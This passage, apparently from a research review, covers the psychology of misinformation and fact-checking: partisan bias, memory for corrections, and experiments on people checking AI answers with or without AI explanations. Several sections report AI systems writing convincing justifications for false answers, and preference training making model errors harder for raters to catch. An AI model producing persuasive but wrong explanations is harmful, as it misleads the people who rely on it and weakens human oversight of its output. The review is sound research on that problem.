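| Higher score on the reflection test | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | +0.10 (unclear) | +0.29 |
| Extra effect of congenial headlines on reflective people | +0.04 (unclear) | +0.16 |
| Older | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (unclear) | +0.10 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |

The first two rows support both sides. Reflective people were much better at telling true headlines from false ones. Whether a headline fit people's politics mainly affected how readily they answered "true". Unlike reflective people, more educated people were not clearly better at judging headlines, and they were slightly more inclined to believe them.

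In the third row, more reflective people showed a larger difference between congenial and uncongenial headlines. This fits the idea that clever people use their reasoning to defend their side, as in motivated numeracy. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and large studies of similar ideas have failed to find it. Prior beliefs could also explain the effect. Pennycook and Rand suggest that more sophisticated thinkers may simply give more weight to what they already believe about the facts.

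Motivated judgement may also depend on the topic. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were better at judging news, including news that contradicted their own positions. On some topics, however, higher ability was associated with more motivated judgement, and complex topics produced more of it than simple ones. Kunda's theory would predict this, because a complex topic gives people more material to justify what they want to believe.

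Two features of the meta-analysis limit what it can show about causes. Nobody knows exactly what the reflection test measures, as Sultan and colleagues acknowledge. People may also have seen more of the headlines that suited their politics, so familiarity could explain some of the partisan effect.

### Cheering in surveys

All these explanations assume that people say what they believe. Some may instead give the answer that makes their party look good, which researchers call cheerleading. Suppose a share k of answers are cheers, meaning that the person answers "true" to every congenial claim and "false" to every uncongenial one. If A and B are the shares of congenial and uncongenial claims that people would accept when answering honestly, the measured gap is

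k + (1 − k)(A − B)

Suppose people believe 50% of both congenial and uncongenial claims, so they have no real bias. If 20% of their answers are cheers for their own side, they would appear to accept 60% of congenial claims and 40% of uncongenial ones, a 20-point gap. Cheering would also reduce measured discernment by a fifth, because those answers don't depend on whether a claim is true.

Paying people for correct answers means they lose money if they support their side with an answer they don't believe. It should also encourage people who haven't thought hard enough to make more effort. But it gives people who sincerely believe something false no reason to change their answer.

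Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, review earlier experiments in which paying people for accurate answers consistently reduced partisan disagreement, though by very different amounts. These experiments mostly used familiar material, such as published economic statistics and headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked. People who give a partisan answer about a well-known statistic may know the correct one and give it when paid for accuracy.

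Stein and colleagues tested claims that participants were unlikely to have seen. They summarised 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals and altered half of them to say the opposite. In the first of three experiments, some participants received a flat fee, while others also gained or lost 10 cents per answer. Payment reduced partisan bias by 33.5%. The second experiment raised the stakes to $1.50, with these results (d′ and c follow from the percentages):

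| | Congenial, flat fee | Uncongenial, flat fee | Congenial, paid for accuracy | Uncongenial, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 63.1% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 38.6% |
| False claims accepted | 51.2% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 22.5% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

Partisan bias fell by only 21.6%, although the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 in lost bonuses. If payment's only effect was to stop people from cheering, the formula implies that about 9% of the flat-fee answers were cheers. Discernment rose more than a drop in cheering would explain, so some participants may also have thought harder or looked things up, though part of the rise could be chance.

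In the third experiment, participants could answer "false" without gaining or losing anything. One group earned $0.50 for correctly answering "true" and lost $1.50 for wrongly answering it, so "true" made sense only if they were more than 75% sure. The bias fell by 39% for true claims and 44% for false ones, but most of it should have disappeared if participants had only used their politics to choose between answers they thought equally likely. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their wrong answers.

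The table also shows why researchers disagree about whether politics affects belief more than truth does. Pennycook and Rand found that people usually believe true headlines from the other side much more than false ones from their own. By contrast, Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes research in which politics counted for more. Politics also counted for more among Stein's flat-fee participants, who accepted 51% of congenial falsehoods and only 33% of uncongenial truths. These claims were so unfamiliar that people could barely tell true from false, so they had little but their politics to go on. Most people can reject an absurd false headline whichever side it favours.

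Payment mainly tests whether people are sincere. A sincere belief can come from a wish or from years of one-sided news, so the bias that remained when people were paid could have either cause. Thaler's experiment comes closer to ruling out both cheering for a party and prior beliefs. Participants who wanted to cheer could already have done so in their first guess, but those who gave a second guess were still more likely to follow messages that favoured their party.

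### What a designer can do

If prior beliefs cause most of the bias, a designer should provide better evidence and show how reliable its sources have been. A reader who gives a claim a 10% chance reaches 31% after one report from a source that is right 80% of the time, 64% after two such independent reports, and 88% after three. Five articles that copy the same press release would count as only one report. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants at first favoured information from their own side, but with outside feedback they learned to trust credible sources regardless of party. They learned less well when they were less sure how reliable the sources were.

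If people think too little, a designer can give them more time or ask them to stop and consider a claim. This is easy to do and seems to help when people know enough to judge the claim. But in Gawronski and colleagues' experiment, extra time improved sensitivity only slightly and left partisan bias unchanged. Asking people to judge accuracy before sharing reduced partisan bias in what they chose to share, which may be reason enough to use such prompts on social media.

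If biased judgement comes from motives, one remedy is to make the evidence less threatening, for example by leaving out party labels that aren't needed to understand a claim. The evidence that motives matter is now fairly strong, but the evidence for this remedy is weak. People who wrote about a cherished value were as biased as people who wrote about a personal failure. Kunda's review suggests asking people to explain their verdict to someone else, as long as they know they will have to do so before they see the evidence.

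A designer who can include only one of these should probably choose the evidence. It directly addresses mistaken prior beliefs and gives people who stop to think information to reason from. It also helps with motives, because clear evidence makes an unwarranted conclusion harder to justify.

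## Remembering what was found true or false

A fact-check is useful only as long as the reader remembers the result and which claim it applies to. Psychologists study how people lose track of these results by telling them which statements are true and which are false, then testing what they remember.

### Spinozan and Cartesian minds

Much of this research goes back to *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990), which tested a disagreement between two seventeenth-century philosophers. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then judge whether it is true. Spinoza thought that people accept an idea in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

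Gilbert and colleagues compare the two kinds of mind to libraries. In the Cartesian library, staff read each new book and tag it blue for nonfiction or red for fiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. In the Spinozan library, staff tag only fiction. This saves a lot of work if most books are nonfiction, but a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone reads and tags it.

Both libraries classify every book correctly once the staff have finished, so the difference appears only if something interrupts the staff. A Cartesian librarian would then say that a new novel is still unread, while a Spinozan one would take it for fact. If people's minds are Spinozan, interrupting them as they learn whether a statement is true or false should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

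### The interruption experiments

In the first experiment, 35 students read invented vocabulary, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", that supposedly came from the Hopi language. The word "true" or "false" appeared after most of the statements. Sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In the second experiment, students saw smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. Here the interruption was to decide whether a tone was high or low. The table shows how often students later remembered the verdict correctly:

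| | True items | False items |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, no interruption | 55% | 55% |
| Vocabulary, interrupted | 58% | 35% |
| Faces, no interruption | 60% | 65% |
| Faces, interrupted | 65% | 35% |

Interruption damaged memory only for the false items, as Spinoza's account predicts. In the experiment with faces, telling students that a smile was fake before they saw it protected them no better than telling them afterwards. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Speed-reading a false statement about glarks made them more likely to judge it true later.

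Each student had only two interrupted false items, so the figures are based on few answers. The 35% for faces comes from 36 answers by 18 students. Not all the forgotten verdicts turned into false beliefs. In the vocabulary experiment, interruption lowered correct answers for false statements by 20 percentage points, but the share of these statements that students called true rose by only 12 points, from 21% to 33%.

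Gilbert and two colleagues tested the effect on people's decisions in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe, participants played the judge in robbery cases and read crime reports with the true statements in black and the false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Undistracted participants recommended about 7 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6 when they made it look less serious. Distracted participants recommended prison terms nearly twice as long in the first case as in the second. They also misremembered more of the false statements as true. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read about.

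### False statements without a distraction

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, tested whether distraction causes the problem, in which case a reader who checks a claim in a quiet room would have little to worry about. They used French versions of the crime reports. In their first experiment, 74 students listened to two speakers taking turns, knowing that one spoke only the truth and the other only falsehoods. Half of the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have").

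Students judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse, whether or not they were counting verbs. The effect size (d) was 0.48 for those who were counting and 0.57 for those who weren't. Both groups also mistook false statements for true ones more often than true ones for false. Counting verbs made their memory worse overall but didn't increase this bias.

A second experiment, with the text on screen in green and red, gave the same pattern. Its 43 students were too few to rule out a modest effect of distraction. The distracted students also responded correctly to only 18% of the distracting items, so some may have largely ignored them. But the main finding doesn't depend on the distraction task, because students who had nothing else to do still let statements they knew to be false affect their judgement.

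When the memory test included statements the students had never heard, they called these false more often than true, so the bias was also not just a habit of answering "true". Pantazi and colleagues suggest that people remember a statement but forget whether it was labelled true or false, and take its familiarity as a sign that it is true.

How the statements were presented mattered more than distraction. In the last experiment, students read a short summary of each crime and then saw the other statements one at a time, each with "true" or "false" printed underneath. Overall, they no longer mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse. It may be easier to store a statement together with its label when the statement stands alone. A story also makes its details seem plausible by linking them together.

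### Forgotten labels and guesses

Most of these memory tests don't separate memory from guessing. When people have forgotten a label, they guess, and if they mostly guess "true", they will seem to remember true labels better than false ones. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) separated the two. Its 208 German-speaking participants saw 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam without additives. A green badge marked a claim as true, a red one marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge, supposedly because nobody had checked them. For one group, three-quarters of the badges were green, and for the other, three-quarters were red.

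This design tests three theories. On the Cartesian account, people should remember both badges equally well. On the Spinozan account, they should remember red badges better, because a true claim gets no tag in memory and looks the same as an unchecked one. On the third account, people tag whatever surprises them, so they should remember the rarer badge in each group better.

The analysis assumes that each answer comes from a series of steps. A person recognises a claim with probability R and then remembers its badge with probability M. If the badge is gone, the person guesses that there was one with probability F, and that it was green with probability T. A person who doesn't recognise the claim may still guess that it was on the list (O) and then make the same two guesses, with probabilities F′ and T′. The share of false claims that people call true is therefore

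R × (1 − M) × F × T + (1 − R) × O × F′ × T′

In the group that saw mostly green badges, this comes to

0.64 × 0.34 × 0.57 × 0.66 + 0.36 × 0.25 × 0.76 × 0.73 = 0.13

The first three rows of the table are the study's estimates, and the last two follow from them:

| | Mostly green badges | Mostly red badges |
|---|---|---|
| Remember a green ("true") badge | 62% | 61% |
| Remember a red ("false") badge | 66% | 57% |
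| Guess green after forgetting which badge it was | 66% | 26% |
| False claims called true | 13% | 7% |
| True claims called false | 6% | 19% |

Both groups remembered green and red badges about equally well, and the small differences were not statistically significant. This supports the Cartesian account. But the mistakes in the last two rows make the first group seem biased towards truth and the second towards falsehood. This is only because the two groups guessed differently.

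*Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) returned to stories, but guessing makes its results particularly hard to interpret. Participants read a 40-sentence story about an everyday event, such as friends having dinner. The font colour marked 30 sentences as true and 10 as false. In the second of two studies, with 248 people, participants who saw clearly different colours later gave the correct label for about 69% of the true sentences and 37% of the false ones (calculated from the reported odds). Because most sentences were marked true, anyone who had forgotten a label did well to guess "true", so this gap doesn't show that people store true and false labels differently.

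More worryingly, people who mistook a false sentence for a true one were about as sure as people who answered correctly, so a reader can't rely on feeling doubtful when a label is missing from memory. Making the two colours easier to tell apart didn't reduce these mistakes. In the first study, people also recognised fewer sentences with labels (73% to 75%) than without them (about 80%), and the labels made them less confident in their answers.

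### What survives of Gilbert's account

The finding that people come to treat known falsehoods as true has held up well, at least for details in a story, and it appears even without the distraction that Gilbert thought necessary. Gilbert's explanation, that people accept every statement as they understand it, has held up less well. Richter and colleagues found that people begin to reject some false statements automatically while reading, which they could hardly do if that explanation were right. The supposed advantage of false labels also disappears when Nadarevic and Bell's method removes the guesses.

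The original vocabulary may have exaggerated the effect. Nadarevic and Bell point out that learning that a *monishna* is not a star tells a language student almost nothing, so participants had little reason to remember the label "false". Learning that Sydney is not Australia's capital is more useful. In an earlier experiment that also removed guesses, people who weren't distracted remembered the label "true" better than the label "false" for this kind of vocabulary, but not for trivia.

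The error most likely arises in memory, after people have understood the statement and its label. They remember the statement, forget the label, and assume whichever label seems likely, which is usually "true" for someone who mostly reads true things.

### How repetition makes a claim seem true

People can also come to believe a claim that was never labelled true or false. In the illusory truth effect, a claim seems more believable because the person has encountered it before. They may feel that other people must believe it too, or they may find it easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Antes and colleagues describe an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which the colour of the text affected whether people believed a statement. Readers judged statements in easily legible print true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but did not do so for statements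 in yellow on white.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested how seeing a claim once affects belief in it. They used 12 little-known claims, half of them true, such as that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. In their second experiment, people who had seen the false claims a week earlier rated their truth at 5.06 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.29 among people who had never seen them. The effect size is about d = 0.46, calculated from the reported test statistic.

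The effect of one encounter isn't reliable, though. It didn't appear when people rated the claims about a minute after reading them, and in the first experiment the increase for false claims was smaller and not statistically significant. Ecker and colleagues consider the effect well established in general but small after one exposure. The danger from the false capercaillie claim is greater if the reader keeps encountering the 70% figure, since each repetition makes it more familiar without adding evidence.

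### How long a correction lasts

The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep using a false claim in reasoning after a clear and credible correction. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the supposed link between childhood vaccinations and autism, which led some parents to refuse to vaccinate their children. A likely cause is that a question about the topic brings the claim to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes a separate effort that can fail.

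Undistracted students who heard the crime reports already knew the speaker was lying when they heard each false statement. They had every reason to ignore the lies, but their judgements still shifted by a d of 0.57. Most studies of continued influence instead present a claim as fact and correct it later, which probably makes the claim harder to give up.

Ecker and colleagues found that corrections can fade within a week. A fact-checking account simply repeated each claim with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a tick or cross. The experimenters asked participants how far they believed each claim, and also asked indirect questions that they could answer by reasoning from the claim without seeing it again. These are the average scores out of 10 for false claims in the second experiment, where a lower score is better:

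| | Belief, same day | Belief, a week later | Reasoning, same day | Reasoning, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the claim | 3.88 | 5.06 | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| Saw only the correction | 2.37 | 3.99 | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| Saw the claim, then the correction | 1.92 | 3.82 | 3.49 | 4.98 |

People who had seen neither the claim nor a correction scored 4.29 for belief and 5.01 for reasoning. A week after reading a correction, participants therefore reasoned like people who had seen neither. The correction still helped those who had seen the claim, since people who had seen the claim alone scored higher on both measures, but most of its immediate benefit had gone.

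Confirmations of true claims lasted better than corrections of false ones. People who read that a claim was true believed it about as strongly after a week as on the same day, although the effect on their reasoning shrank. A vague feeling of familiarity makes a claim seem true, which agrees with the verdict on a true claim but conflicts with the verdict on a false one. When they conflict, people usually forget the verdict before the feeling fades.

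### Whether corrections can backfire

A correction usually has to repeat the false claim. Some researchers, including Lewandowsky and Ecker in 2012, therefore advised writers to repeat it as little as possible, in case readers remembered the claim and forgot that it was false. When a correction increases false belief in this way, the result is called a familiarity backfire effect. The risk should be greatest when readers have never heard the claim, because the correction introduces them to it.

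Ecker and colleagues tested exactly this case in three experiments with 1,718 people in total. They compared people who had read only the correction a week earlier with people who had read nothing:

| | Reasoning score, no exposure | Reasoning score, correction only |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Experiment 3, easy second task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| Experiment 3, hard second task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

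The first experiment found a small backfire effect. The second, larger experiment found none, and in the third the correction helped people who had an easy second task. Across the experiments, the reasoning scores were about nine times as likely if corrections have no effect after a week as if they do. Direct belief ratings showed no backfire in any experiment. Ecker and colleagues conclude that the advice against repeating a false claim was unwarranted. Repeating the claim once may even help, because readers can see what the correction contradicts, but further repetitions only make the claim more familiar.

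In the third experiment, a second task tested the effect of cognitive load. Before each correction, participants saw a pattern of dots that they had to recognise afterwards. Four dots in a line were easy to remember, but seven scattered dots took up much of their working memory. With the hard pattern, the correction no longer improved people's reasoning a week later. The load did not have this effect on confirmations of true claims, perhaps because familiarity alone was enough to support them.

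This is better evidence of harm from cognitive load than the experiment in which students held five digits in mind and judged headlines almost as well as usual. A reader under load may understand a correction but fail to store it. Even this evidence is mixed, though, because belief ratings under the two loads hardly differed (4.16 and 4.02), perhaps because seeing the claim again reminded people of the verdict. The experiment varied the load rather than comparing people, so it can't show whether those with a larger working memory or higher intelligence accept corrections more readily.

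### Recording the result of a check

A written record doesn't fade in a week, but it helps only if the reader finds the verdict whenever the claim comes up again. The safest arrangement is to keep the claim, verdict, reason and source together. For the capercaillie claim, the record might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | Diversionary feeding raised the capercaillie's breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70% |
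| Verdict | False |
| Reason | 85% of hens on camera in fed areas had chicks, against 37% elsewhere; the article has no count of predator sightings |
| Source | Lambin's 2025 article on saving the capercaillie |

None of these experiments tested such a record, but several findings support its parts. Repeating the claim in full does little harm and makes clear what the verdict applies to. Including the reason matters because a bare "FALSE" is easy to forget. Ecker and colleagues deliberately left explanations out of their corrections because earlier studies had found that people remember a correction better when it includes details. The source lets readers recheck a verdict they doubt and see whether two verdicts rest on the same evidence.

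Each claim should also have its own entry. Colouring the false sentences in a long report leaves them inside a story that makes them seem plausible. This arrangement misled Pantazi's students and Antes's readers. Antes and colleagues suggest crossing out false sentences instead, though they didn't test this.

Claims that nobody has checked need a label too. Antes and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and others in which "False" stamps on some headlines made the unstamped ones seem more accurate, even when they were false. In the advertising experiment, participants remembered that a claim had no badge only 26% to 36% of the time, compared with about 60% for a green or red badge. Marking a claim "unchecked" prevents readers from later assuming it was approved.

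Keeping records takes time, so it isn't worth doing for everything. If an entry takes one minute to write and repeating the check would take five, the entry saves time on average when the chance of needing the result again is more than one in five. A lower chance is enough if the reader might otherwise trust a faulty memory and not check at all. The best time to write the entry is straight after the check, while the source is still open.

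## Tools that show people the evidence

A written record saves people from repeating a check, and software can make the check itself faster. Some tools find the part of a source that bears on a claim and let the reader judge whether the claim is true. Others also give a verdict. This saves more time, but a reader who accepts the verdict without checking it is still relying on an unchecked claim.

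### The whole article, three passages or an explanation

The experiment with the capercaillie answers compared both kinds of tool with no tool. Irons and colleagues randomly assigned 162 Americans to three groups of 54. One group had the whole article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that an ordinary search program picked as the closest match to the answer's words. The third saw only a short AI-written explanation, after being told that a different AI would check each answer and explain its view. Everyone judged 15 answers, five on each of three articles, and about 30% of them were false.

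| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

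Both tools saved time and made the work feel easier, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. People with explanations took 45% less time, and their accuracy was about five points lower. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers, while a perfect checker would have accepted about 70%. A designer who looked only at time and accuracy might choose the explanation and miss that people accepted too many answers.

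### How many false answers got through

The averages are enough to estimate how many false answers each group accepted. Write w for the share of answers that are false, with H and FA again the shares of true and false answers that people accept. Then

acceptance = (1 − w) × H + w × FA

accuracy = (1 − w) × H + w × (1 − FA)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes H and leaves w × (2 × FA − 1), so

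FA = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) / (2 × w)

With w at 0.3, the three groups come to

whole article: 0.5 + (0.715 − 0.857) / 0.6 = 0.26

three passages: 0.5 + (0.647 − 0.831) / 0.6 = 0.19

AI explanation: 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6 = 0.60

The other figures in this table follow in the same way:

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
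| True answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Errors missed per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| True answers rejected per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

These are approximations, because 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the real share of false answers was 27% or 33%, the acceptance rates for false answers would shift by about three points at most. The estimates fit the researchers' direct comparison of accuracy on the false answers, in which people with explanations did far worse than people with the article (d = 1.18) or the passages (d = 1.78). Dividing the estimated gaps of 33 and 40 points by those effect sizes implies a standard deviation of 23 to 28 points between individuals, which is plausible because each person judged only four or five false answers.

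Overall accuracy doesn't show the difference because the two kinds of mistake offset each other. Compared with the article, the explanation made people miss 10 more errors per 100 answers but reject 5 fewer true answers. Sensitivity was almost the same in all three groups. The explanation mainly shifted people's cut-off for accepting an answer, so they accepted nearly everything.

If only 5% of the answers had been false and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have made the fewest mistakes, about 5 per 100 answers, compared with 10 with the article and 16 with the passages. But it would still have accepted 60% of the false answers, which the check is meant to catch.

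The cost rule gives a different ranking. With a 5% chance of error, a $20 loss and time worth $30 an hour, the average gain per check after subtracting the cost of time is $0.53 with passages, $0.36 with the article and $0.19 with an explanation. These figures exclude the cost of wrongly rejecting true answers, which happened most often with passages. If each wrong rejection costs more than about $2.60, passages no longer give the largest gain.

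The AI was also instructed to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A tool instructed to look for errors might do much better, so 60% isn't a general rate for AI explanations.

### Lists and summaries

The choice of tool had little effect on accuracy for simple answers, such as where a study took place. It mattered for synthesized answers, which combine details from several parts of an article into a list or summary, as the capercaillie claim does. On these, people with the article were more accurate than people with explanations (d = 0.57). They also did somewhat better than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

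The explanation group accepted far more of the synthesized answers than the other groups, and the passage group accepted the fewest. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, and people who couldn't confirm an answer may have rejected it to be safe. The program also searched with the answer's own words, so a false answer could bring up paragraphs that resembled it but miss the one that contradicted it. For a long summary, opening the whole article is probably worth the extra time.

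### Finding evidence and making the decision

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on automation, between machines that only gather information for a person and machines that also recommend a decision. Help with gathering information usually improves performance. When a machine recommends a decision, people tend to relax, learn less about the case and become worse at catching the machine's errors.

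For the capercaillie claim, a search program might return the sentence containing the 85% and 37% figures. The reader still has to notice that neither matches the claimed 35% rise. If a program instead generates an explanation concluding that the figures agree, it has already made the comparison, and the reader may never see the numbers. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a program that selects three paragraphs also leaves out the rest of the text.

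Participants didn't seem to notice the effect on their own judgement. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but their trust in the AI that had produced the answers rose. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more answers (a correlation of 0.57). The causation could run either way, since someone who has accepted 13 of 15 answers will naturally conclude that the AI is good.

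### Convincing but wrong explanations

Si and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2023. Besides the groups that saw only the claims or ten Wikipedia paragraphs, they tested three groups with explanations that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. ChatGPT's ordinary explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether that verdict was right:

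| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were 74% accurate overall with the explanation and 73% accurate with the paragraphs, and they took one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed. Those who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. Reading both the explanation and the paragraphs didn't clearly help, and it took as long as reading the paragraphs alone.

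GPT-3.5 wrote those explanations, and it would be natural to expect better AI to solve the problem. Suppose that the AI is right with probability q and that people react as they did in 2023. Explanations then lead to better judgements than paragraphs when

0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 70%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would average 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. But they could score 95% by copying the AI's verdict without reading anything. A human check of such a system is useful only for catching the remaining 5%, and that is where explanations did harm.

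More accurate models don't seem to write explanations that expose their mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's reasoning. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure. Training on preferences between answers also made errors harder to spot. In one small model's answers to school maths problems, raters caught 72% of a set of difficult errors before this training and 60% after.

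The raters in these tests were other AI models, whose judgments agreed only moderately with people's. In a small comparison, 19 students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting the explanations in a different style and wording them to match the model's real confidence, but neither helped. Raters did better when the explanation contained new information, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or the result of an outside fact-check.

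### Quotations without a verdict

The closest follow-up to the 2023 experiment is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups saw different selections of this output, and a tenth worked without it. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores, for which the checker's verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

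The only display that clearly raised overall accuracy showed search results with word-for-word quotations and no verdict. People who saw it got 73.3% right, against 69.3% without help. When the AI checker's unseen verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, so they did no detectable harm. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people were significantly less accurate than those without help.

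The gain from quotations is less certain than the harm from verdicts. With nine displays to compare, a gain this strong would appear by chance nearly one time in five if the tests were independent. The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool working unaided judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. In that round, quotations no longer helped people on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that helps newcomers may therefore not help people who check claims every day.

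### Evidence on the same page

People seldom click on citations, partly, it seems, because checking takes effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, note that explanations had mostly led people to rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong. They studied when people instead use explanations to check the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that across their five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone.

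Putting the evidence on the same page reduces that effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. For each claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They were doing a paid task about accuracy, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

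Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. The researchers had first planned to ask them whether each claim was true, but in early trials people read the evidence and ignored the AI. In the final version, participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They used wrong verdicts about as often as people who saw no explanation (39% and 32%, compared with 36%). Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations that point to specific evidence may not cause overreliance when that evidence is easy to access. This is plausible, but every group saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Asking for more research also had no downside for participants, which made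 it easy to be cautious.

The explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of people who had one. Reading less matters when a claim leaves out a condition. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy used to build it. The original author had written this about badly placed windmills, and had added that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. A quotation shows the missing condition only if the quoted passage is long enough to include it.

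Readers also need to know where a quotation comes from. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or use of statistics. A false claim with a precise percentage would easily seem reliable by that standard.

### Confidence marks and warnings

A confidence mark should help readers decide where to focus their attention, but they disagree about what it means. Some of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This* took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One said that high confidence would mean the AI had already checked, so she wouldn't need to.

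The same study showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were false, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers marked some answers as high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answers were right.

On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence 0.15 points more accurate than those marked as low confidence, and true answers about 0.15 points more accurate than false ones. The confidence marks were meaningless, but they affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects were small. The experiment didn't test how much reliable marks would help, and participants saw only screenshots, so they couldn't open any sources.

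In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence scores were a good guide to how often it was right, but people who saw a verdict with a score still relied on the verdict too much when it was wrong. The scores were more useful for deciding which claims a person should check. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. This method was right for 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people had quotations, it was right for 91.3%.

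This arrangement spares people from checking 85% of the sentences, but nobody looks at the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that about 125 of the 1,638 verdicts accepted without a check were wrong. Checking a small random sample of the accepted verdicts would at least show how common these mistakes are.

General warnings don't seem to help much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for an airline, hospital or employer. People usually consult these chatbots to get something done, not to test their accuracy. The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. A fall in reliance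 may therefore only mean that people have become more willing to reject any answer, right or wrong.

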